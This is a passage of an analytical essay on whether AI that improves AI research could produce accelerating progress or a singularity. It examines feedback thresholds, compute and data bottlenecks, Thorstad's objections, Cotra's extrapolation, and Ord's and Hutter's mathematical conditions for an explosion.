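Nobody has measured this effect directly. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI tools gave engineers no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had meanwhile reported a fourfold gain. That is 9 per cent per point, compounded, which is well below the threshold.

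They think this is, if anything, too high, because the staff probably overestimated and labour is only one input to research. The staff were also rating Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model.

The threshold is as uncertain as the 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and each implies a different threshold if research effort triples every year.

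| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (initial training of the largest models) | 0.8 | 18 per cent |
| 3-fold (initial training; the value they use) | 1.0 | 15 per cent |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13 per cent |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

Under the tenfold estimate that Anson Ho of Epoch AI published in February 2026, a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough. Newer data on research effort would instead raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort now grows fivefold a year while efficiency still triples, the return falls to about 0.7 and the threshold rises to about 23 per cent.

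Cunningham and colleagues also believe that the 9 per cent is rising. The move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 barely helped researchers, while the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them far more. The AI Futures Project cites surveys in which Anthropic employees reported that AI had made them 1.25 times as productive at coding, and then four times as productive seven months later. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, seven months is about eight points, so the gain would be 15 per cent per point, right at the threshold. But Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend. The AI Futures Project corrects for this by treating those seven months as about a year of normal progress, which lowers the figure to about 8 per cent. A rise is plausible, but these surveys are too rough to show how large it is.

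### People, experiments and data

The elasticities can also fall. If one input to research becomes scarce, adding more of the others yields less and less progress, and feedback that was above the threshold can drop below it.

The bottleneck AI researchers mention most is computing power for experiments. In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews by Forethought, most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already queuing for computers, so having many more researchers would not speed up progress enormously. An estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing power in 2024 on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. Human judgement could also become a bottleneck if AI learns to run experiments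 but not to choose them.

How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. If research effort is the square root of labour times computing power, a hundred times as much labour gives ten times the effort. Now suppose the two are much stronger complements, so that effort *R* depends on labour *L* and computing power *E* through

1/*R* = ½ (1/*L* + 1/*E*).

If labour and computing power both start at 1, a hundredfold increase in labour doesn't quite double the effort, and even an infinite increase would only double it. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to test which kind of formula fits AI companies better, but their results were inconclusive.

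A shortage of computing power could also make better algorithms useless. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been much faster for large training runs than for small ones, which suggests that many improvements help only at scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 10, raising *A* from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising *A* to 1,000 adds nothing more. They also suggest, though, that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected ever larger computers. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for other methods.

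Data is the other possible limit. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Better filtering of web text probably gives a one-time gain. Practice tasks for reinforcement learning are easier to keep supplying, and AI can help write them.

### Growth spurts

Even a feedback that does cross the threshold may not stay there, because AI will improve some parts of training more than others. Suppose training has two parts with efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂, and their costs add up, so that

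1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

If two parts of training each account for half the cost and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total cost falls from 1 to 0.505, so training as a whole becomes less than twice as efficient. Further work on the improved part could lower the total by at most another 0.005. Progress would look explosive while the easy part was improving and then stall until AI could also improve the other. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast.

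The NanoGPT speedrun provides some evidence of this pattern. Human contributors improve the training code at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The returns on human labour fell much more slowly. The comparison uses one agent run on one small model, so it shows only how such a spurt might end.

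The acceleration could also stay confined to narrow skills. The core loop would keep running if AI got better at improving algorithms and at nothing else. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would also affect other tasks that are easy to check, such as software and much of mathematics, while messier work would change slowly. The acceleration could become broad if the narrow system discovered, for example, a way for models to learn new skills from very few examples while in use.

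### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that a long period of accelerating growth would then carry them orders of magnitude beyond it.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. For every billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. His example closest to AI is semiconductors. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, including Jones, found that keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline in productivity, because it comes from the problem and has little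 to do with who is working on it.

He is right that β is above zero, but the outcome depends on whether β exceeds λ. Over those 43 years, at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold. Research effort rose only eighteen-fold, which implies a return to research of about 5. If chips had been doing the research, and their contribution had grown in proportion to their transistors, they would have supplied far more extra effort than the work required. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find while growth still accelerates, provided that what the research produces also does research. New drugs don't discover drugs, so the decline there was bound to slow progress. Algorithms could do better, but their estimated return of about 1 leaves much less margin than the figure for chips.

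The same numbers affect Thorstad's criticism of Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* is one of the best-known defences of the intelligence explosion. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper explains that Bostrom treated the effort behind the doubling of computer capacity as roughly constant, when it was growing. Correcting this error weakens Bostrom's argument but does not reverse it, because the effort grew much more slowly than the capacity.

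Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth. This is Amdahl's law applied to algorithms. If a tenth of the running time can't shrink, the algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. This is a good argument against growth that goes on forever, but a weaker one against a large, limited acceleration, since even a tenfold speedup in research would be extraordinary.

He makes a similar point about physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms across, a new chip factory costs billions of dollars, and nobody can suddenly mine materials or build power stations thousands of times faster. These limits apply mainly to hardware. Better algorithms would let the same chips do more, but algorithms must have a limit too, and if researchers are already close to it, the feedback will not last long.

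Finally, Thorstad observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in things like chess ratings and weather prediction. He concludes that intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs. But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. A straight line in chess ratings, as on a capability index, means exponentially rising odds of success. Cunningham and colleagues show that the choice of scale cancels out of their condition. The condition depends on how much extra research the more capable AI can do, which is also the quantity they know least about.

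In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, which assesses this and other criticism by philosophers, judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could change models' abilities enough in a short time to matter for safety. A rapid improvement that later stalls, like the 180-fold gain in two years, would fit both positions.

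### From a doubled pace to a year

Cotra reached a much more dramatic conclusion the day after METR published its assessment. She calculated that doubling the overall pace requires algorithmic progress to be two to three times as fast and four to nine times the research labour. She then raised the labour estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

The September calibration can be used to check that last adjustment. With a return to research of 1, effort has to rise in proportion to efficiency. After six months at double the old pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would be 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. Keeping up that pace would then take about 12 times the labour, if twice the effort brings twice the discoveries. After six months at triple the old pace, it would take about 81 times. Cotra's figure of ten therefore fits a doubling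 of the pace but is much too low for a tripling, unless the return to research is now higher than Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

Cotra's extrapolation, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, is simpler. About a year of progress took AI from modestly affecting the pace of research to roughly doubling it. At the new pace, the same amount of progress should take six months and double the pace again. The next doubling would take three months, the one after that six weeks, and so on, so all these further doublings would fit within a year. Cotra calls this inference naive. She expects progress to reach a ceiling on software efficiency before it becomes infinite, but she thinks that ceiling is very far away, so she concludes that "extreme superintelligence" could arrive within a year.

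Several assumptions carry this result:

- METR's central estimate is correct, and AI caused nearly all of the speed-up.
- Each doubling of the pace takes the same amount of progress as the last.
- Computing power for experiments doesn't hold research back when the pace is four, eight or sixteen times the old one.
- Developers can train new models and put them to work within ever shorter periods.

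The second assumption determines how quickly progress would accelerate. If each doubling of the pace took twice as much progress as the one before, every doubling would take a year. If it took three times as much, the next doubling would take 18 months and the one after that 27. Progress would still speed up in both cases, but we could no longer conclude that superintelligence would arrive within a year. We can't tell from one observed doubling how much progress later ones would take.

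### Whether Cotra and the September calibration disagree

Cotra had later data than the September calculation, which used a fourfold gain that staff reported in the spring. METR's evidence ran to late October, by which time Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a twelvefold gain from internal models.

The two calculations also ask different things. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would accelerate with outside inputs held fixed, while METR measured progress at a company whose inputs were still growing. Under those conditions, a feedback well below the threshold can double the pace. Suppose each unit of progress leads to half a unit more through better AI researchers. That half leads to a quarter, and so on, for a total of

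1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2.

The pace eventually doubles and stays there as long as the company keeps adding people and chips at the usual rate. If it stopped adding them, progress would fade. A gain of 9 per cent per point, against a threshold of 15 per cent, gives a feedback strength of 0.6, which would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast but still not self-sustaining.

METR's finding is therefore compatible with the September calibration, but Cotra's extrapolation is not. Her extrapolation requires feedback above the threshold, and a doubled pace alone doesn't show that the feedback is that strong. The speed of the change does support her somewhat. With a constant strength of 0.6, the effect would take years to build up, but Anthropic's pace roughly doubled within about a year. This suggests that each index point now adds more to research than it used to, which Lifland and colleagues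 also infer from METR's figures.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines each stage of the loop using the new evidence. He concludes that higher capability adds much more research labour than he had thought, and he slightly raises his estimate of how much progress a given amount of research effort brings. If other causes contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, as METR believes, AI research had become easier for a while.

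Davidson changes his mind least about whether extra labour increases total research effort when computing power is limited. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. He finds it more plausible that computing power caps progress at several times today's pace, a moderate view that METR's data don't test. He thinks the evidence favours accelerating progress but writes that "It could still go either way."

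Others who take METR's result very seriously also give Cotra's naive timetable less than even odds. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according to Häggström. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027. One of their forecasts assumes that the recent pace continues without further acceleration, and it still has this AI arriving by the end of that year. Full automation could therefore come soon even if the feedback is below the threshold.

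The moderate view about computing power will remain hard to test while developers keep adding chips. A direct test would require increasing research labour while keeping the stock of chips fixed, and no leading developer has a commercial reason to do that.

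## Whether sustained acceleration would amount to a singularity

If AI research kept speeding itself up on a fixed stock of chips, that alone would not be enough for a singularity in the mathematical sense. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) adopts this sense, which requires some observable quantity to change by an infinite amount in a finite time. Not all accelerating curves do this, however steep they become.

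### Why acceleration need not reach infinity

The table compares three curves that start at 1 and double in the first year. The exponential curve keeps doubling once a year. On the double-exponential curve, the number of doublings per year rises by 50 per cent each year. On the hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes 80 per cent as long as the one before.

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
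|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 17 |
| 4 | 16 | 279 | 148 |
| 4.9 | 30 | about 6,100 | about 189,000 |
| 5 | 32 | about 9,300 | infinite |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10³⁴ | no value |

The double exponential is ahead of the hyperbola from the end of the first year until about halfway through the fifth. The hyperbola still reaches infinity, because its doubling times have a finite sum:

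1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 5 years.

Doublings also get shorter on the double-exponential curve, and the hundredth takes only about nine days. But they shrink too slowly for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Far along the curve, the *n*th doubling takes roughly 2.5/*n* years, and the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … eventually passes any number.

Whether a curve reaches infinity has little bearing on how soon anything dramatic happens. If each doubling took only 0.07 per cent less time than the last, the curve would still reach infinity, but it would take about 1,430 years. In practice, the double exponential would be far more explosive.

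### A test for continuous growth

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a general test. Suppose capability *A* grows continuously, at a speed *f*(*A*) that depends only on the level it has reached and never falls to zero. Climbing a small distance d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). The whole climb from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity therefore takes

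*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), added up from *A*₀ to infinity.

If this total is finite, there is a singularity at *t*\*. The total is infinite when *f*(*A*) is proportional to *A*, which gives exponential growth, and when *f*(*A*) is *A* log *A*, which gives double exponential growth. When *f*(*A*) is *A*² and *A* starts at 1, the total is 1.

Economists usually make growth proportional to a power of *A*, as in the Jones model. In those equations, everything faster than exponential reaches infinity, so the double exponential never appears. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give the latest possible date for such a model. If capability always grows at a speed of at least *aAᵖ*, with *p* above 1, it reaches infinity within a time of

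*A*₀^(1 − *p*) / (*a*(*p* − 1)).

For the hyperbola in the table, *a* is about 0.62 per year and *p* about 1.32, which gives five years.

Jafari and colleagues propose that developers estimate *p* from their own records, by measuring how steeply the rate of improvement rises with capability. A value above 1 would be a warning of runaway growth, but it can't show that a singularity is coming, because the integral extends to infinite capability and the records cover only a short part of that range. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability is still finite on every date, even though the first three months look like the start of a hyperbola.

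### A hyperbola that fitted for two thousand years

The 1960 paper whose population curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026 is a good example of how such a forecast fails. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the world's population since the time of Christ and fitted them with

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *t* is the year. The typical error was about 7 per cent. Their explanation was a feedback: people who can communicate cooperate against nature, so a larger population grows faster per person. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same equation to predict the date of infinity to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

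On this curve, each doubling takes about half the time that remains. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The formula gives about 205 billion people by the start of 2026, when the real number was a little over 8 billion.

The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, and birth rates then fell. Yet the formula's totals stayed fairly accurate for decades. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the historian Alan MacEachern, who dates the formula's first clear failures to around 1993. So the feedback began to weaken some thirty years before anyone could see it in the totals. An index of AI capability could likewise stay close to an accelerating curve for a while after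 the process behind it had changed.

Von Foerster did not believe in the infinity, according to Time, and used the equation to get attention for population control.

### Why a loop needs ever shorter generations

Population grows almost continuously, but AI models arrive one at a time. Someone has to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone placed 30 metres from its own loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. We hear a smooth howl only because those steps are short, whereas the steps in AI research can last months or years.

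A fixed delay between new models can prevent capability from reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose that capability, *A*, starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of *A*² per year. It reaches infinity after one year. If instead a new model arrives only once a year and adds the square of the old model's capability, capability is 2 after one year, and then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in the following years. Growth still accelerates, but capability is finite on every date.

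If the generation time is fixed, only a finite number of generations can fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The total gain by that date is therefore finite, however the gains grow from one generation to the next. The same holds if generations get shorter but never shorter than some minimum, even one second.

Ord proves a theorem that covers every case. In a loop of this kind, capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two things are true:

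- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- Capability grows without bound as the generations go by.

If the generation times don't add up to a finite total, only finitely many generations happen before any given date. If capability has a ceiling, even infinitely many generations can't raise it past that ceiling. But if all the generations fit into, say, two years, and capability eventually passes every level, it does so within those two years.

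A very good result on one condition can't make up for a failure on the other. Suppose generations take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on, with the *n*th taking 12/*n* months. The first thousand take about seven and a half years and the first million about fourteen, but the total has no limit. Even if each generation multiplied capability a trillionfold, there would be no singularity. If each generation instead takes half as long as the last, capability reaches infinity in two years even when every generation adds just one point. (The gains may even shrink, though not as fast as in Chalmers's case of halving gains, where they add up to a finite amount.)

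### A floor of one month

The next table compares three loops in which every generation doubles capability. In one loop, every generation takes 12 months. In the other two, the generation time starts at 12 months and halves with each generation, but in one of these it can't fall below one month.

| Months elapsed | Always 12 months | Halves, with a one-month floor | Halves, with no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
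| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 22.5 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 24 | 4 | 32 | infinite |
| 36 | 8 | 131,072 | no value |
| 60 | 32 | 2.2 trillion | no value |

The loops with and without a floor are identical for 22 and a half months. The next generation then takes about 30 days with the floor and 23 days without it. An observer would have to tell the loops apart by this one-week difference in a single release, and it would appear only about three weeks before the loop without a floor has passed every level and the other has reached 32.

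With the floor, acceleration stops once generations take a month each, and capability then grows as an ordinary exponential, doubling every month, or 4,096-fold a year. If each generation added a fixed amount instead of doubling capability, growth with the floor would become linear and capability would reach only 42 after five years, while without the floor it would still reach infinity at month 24. The size of the gains therefore barely affects whether there is a singularity, but it largely determines what happens in any loop that could really exist.

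### What keeps generations from getting shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can already rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But a scaffold is a small part of what makes a system capable, and if the model inside it never changes, the improvements should soon run out. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet light for printing chips, by contrast, could take decades.

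Training falls in between. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson puts a leading model's training run at about three months and asks how much this would delay a software explosion once AI does all the research. He starts with a simple argument. Suppose software efficiency must double five times before the pace of research doubles. For the whole loop to go twice as fast, training runs must also take half as long. A company can achieve this by using a sixth doubling to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better one in the same time. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

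This assumes that developers shorten their training runs gradually, before AI takes over the research. Davidson also built a rough model in which AI takes over the research suddenly and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass before capability reaches infinity in that model.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run took 30 days | First training run took 100 days |
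|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 (and a faster start) | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining delays the explosion by a factor of two to three and a half, but doesn't prevent it. The model reaches infinity only because it sets no minimum training time, so training keeps getting faster as algorithms improve. Davidson acknowledges that real progress would hit some other limit first. He also warns that retraining could slow progress much more if companies can't spread a training run over enough chips at once.

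A floor of even a few weeks would matter for Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the pace doubles after six months, then three months, then six weeks. If each doubling required a newly trained model and training still took three months, the schedule would fail at the six-week step. Developers could avoid some of this delay with better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, which don't require a new model. But as Ord points out about scaffolds, these can speed up the loop only until the model itself becomes the limit.

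Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, treat expensive experiments and months of training as the main bottlenecks and find possible workarounds for both. They claim that a runaway loop could happen without additional chips, which requires AI generations to get much shorter but not infinitely short.

### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

Ord's other condition is that capability grows without bound, and Hutter considers whether intelligence can do that. In noughts and crosses, a player who never makes a mistake can't get any better, however fast computers become. Chess also has a perfect strategy, searching every line of play to the end, although no computer could do this in practice. A chess program can keep getting closer to perfect play but can never surpass it.

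Hutter and Shane Legg extended this idea to intelligence in general, which they define as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure gives every agent a score between 0 and 1 based on its expected performance across all the environments it might face, with more weight on the simpler ones. An idealised agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but better and better machines could approach it. On this measure, intelligence has an upper limit and can't explode.

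Hutter doesn't take this as proof, because much depends on the scale used. Suppose a chess program's score *I* rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a year. On the scale 1/(1 − *I*), its score is 10 when *I* is 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, and it reaches infinity at the end of the year. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, where the last steps towards perfection are small. But he also suggests that in a society of near-perfect agents, a tiny advantage might decide who wins, as split seconds do in sport.

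Ord makes the same point using the example of reliability. A system that succeeds on 99 per cent of tasks completes about a hundred between failures, on average. At 100 per cent that number becomes infinite, but nothing impossible has happened. METR's time horizon is a measure of this kind. It could become infinite if a model stopped failing at the sorts of task that METR sets, even if the model were still poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas. An infinite score on a narrow test would therefore meet Hutter's definition of a singularity but would not matter much.

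The practical importance of the ceiling on intelligence depends on how far below it people are. Hutter doubts that we are close. He sees no good argument that human intelligence is near the limit of what biology allows, let alone what machines could reach, but he can't rule it out. If he is right, machines could become much more intelligent than people before the ceiling had any effect.

Progress might also level off earlier, because the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits of computing, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. Another limit is the supply of human expertise, which developers now use to improve their training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that machines beyond the human level would have to create better data from scratch, and that this would slow an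 intelligence explosion but not stop it.

Energy sets a harder limit. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature uses at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Jafari and colleagues include this minimum, known as Landauer's limit, among their caps on growth. A one-gigawatt data centre could therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits per second, however good its chips. Adding energy from beyond the Solar System would help only slowly, because nothing travels faster than light. The volume of space within reach grows with the cube of time, which is much slower than exponential growth.

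### Faster thinking and better thinking

Chalmers had already distinguished a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, and Hutter describes how the first could happen without the second. He imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world, with the minds and their world sped up equally. The inhabitants notice no change, except that the outside world seems to slow down. If the speed rises hyperbolically, they live through an infinite future in a finite amount of outside time, but none of them becomes more intelligent. Outside observers see only events too fast to follow, and eventually something that looks like noise.

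The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) recounts the computer scientist Toby Walsh's version of Vinge's point about dogs, which is that a dog will never beat a decent human chess player, no matter how fast it thinks.

But speed does help when the world stays at its normal pace. Hutter grants that an agent that thinks faster than its surroundings has more time to consider each observation and should make better decisions, at least until it has extracted everything useful from the information it has. Unlike a dog, an AI researcher starts with the ability to do research. If it thinks a hundred times as fast as a person, it can analyse each experiment far more thoroughly, but it still has to wait for the experiment to finish.

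Hutter also found it implausible that intelligence could explode on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms. His view would rule out the software explosion that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call the classic scenario in *Three types of intelligence explosion*. He gave little argument for it in 2012, and the roughly 700-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2019 suggests that algorithms had more room for improvement than he thought. However, developers made those gains while their stock of chips was growing very quickly, so the gains don't refute him.

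### The plateau after an explosion

If generation times have a floor and capability has a ceiling, an explosion ends in two steps. Ord describes the whole course in four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generations get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generations reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again, at machine speed.
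4. Capability nears a ceiling, and growth levels off.

The whole trajectory is another S-curve, with an unusually steep middle. If the loop with a one-month floor has a ceiling at about a million times its starting level, it could get near that ceiling in a little over three years. With 12-month generations, the same rise would take twenty years. A plateau follows in both cases, and the data available during phase two would be almost no help in estimating where it lies.

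The ceiling may be below the highest level that intelligence can reach. Ord notes that an explosion might stall early because of weaknesses in the system that started it, or because the system had become too large and complex to improve. Two explosions with different starting points could therefore end at different levels. After an explosion stalled, a new kind of chip or algorithm might start another rise in intelligence.

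A plateau of this sort would do nothing for the cycle claim, which concerns only the period before AI can improve itself.

### How high the bar should be

People who expect a singularity can reply that none of this matters, because hardly any of them expect a literal infinity. Hutter points out that today's computers are extremely far from the physical limits, and that turning the Earth into the best computer physics allows would be close enough to a true singularity.

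This reply is convincing, but a defender now has to show that the rise is large and quick enough to break with history, and a big number alone doesn't show that. If the millionfold gain in the example were in algorithmic efficiency, it would equal about 90 points on Epoch AI's index by the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use, or about two and a half times the distance from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. Even the fastest phase, with efficiency doubling every month, would add about 54 points a year, roughly four times the recent trend. Nobody knows what a model 90 points above today's best could do, or whether the conversion would still hold at that level. Ord points out that an explosion in efficiency mainly supplies more AI labour and need not make any single system more intelligent.

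On the other hand, a break with history might not need sustained acceleration. Ord observes that if AI made research ten times as fast and then never sped it up again, a decade of progress would happen every year. The curve would have the same shape as before, but institutions would have a tenth of the time to adapt.

The strict sense of "singularity" is of little use for assessing the dependence claim. AI that designs better AI doesn't by itself make generation times add up to a finite total or remove the ceiling on capability. A company could automate all its research and still meet neither condition. If no real process can meet both conditions for any broad measure of intelligence, then it is true that there can be no singularity without self-improving AI, but only because no singularity is possible at all.

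Self-improving AI is much more likely to produce a singularity in the looser senses, but other developments could also qualify. Hanson's economy of copied workers, doubling every month, would never reach infinite output, but it would clearly break with the past. The claim that only self-improving AI could cause a singularity becomes more plausible as the required change gets larger and faster. It is fairly strong if a singularity means minds far beyond ours within a few years, and weak if a tenfold speed-up of the economy is enough.
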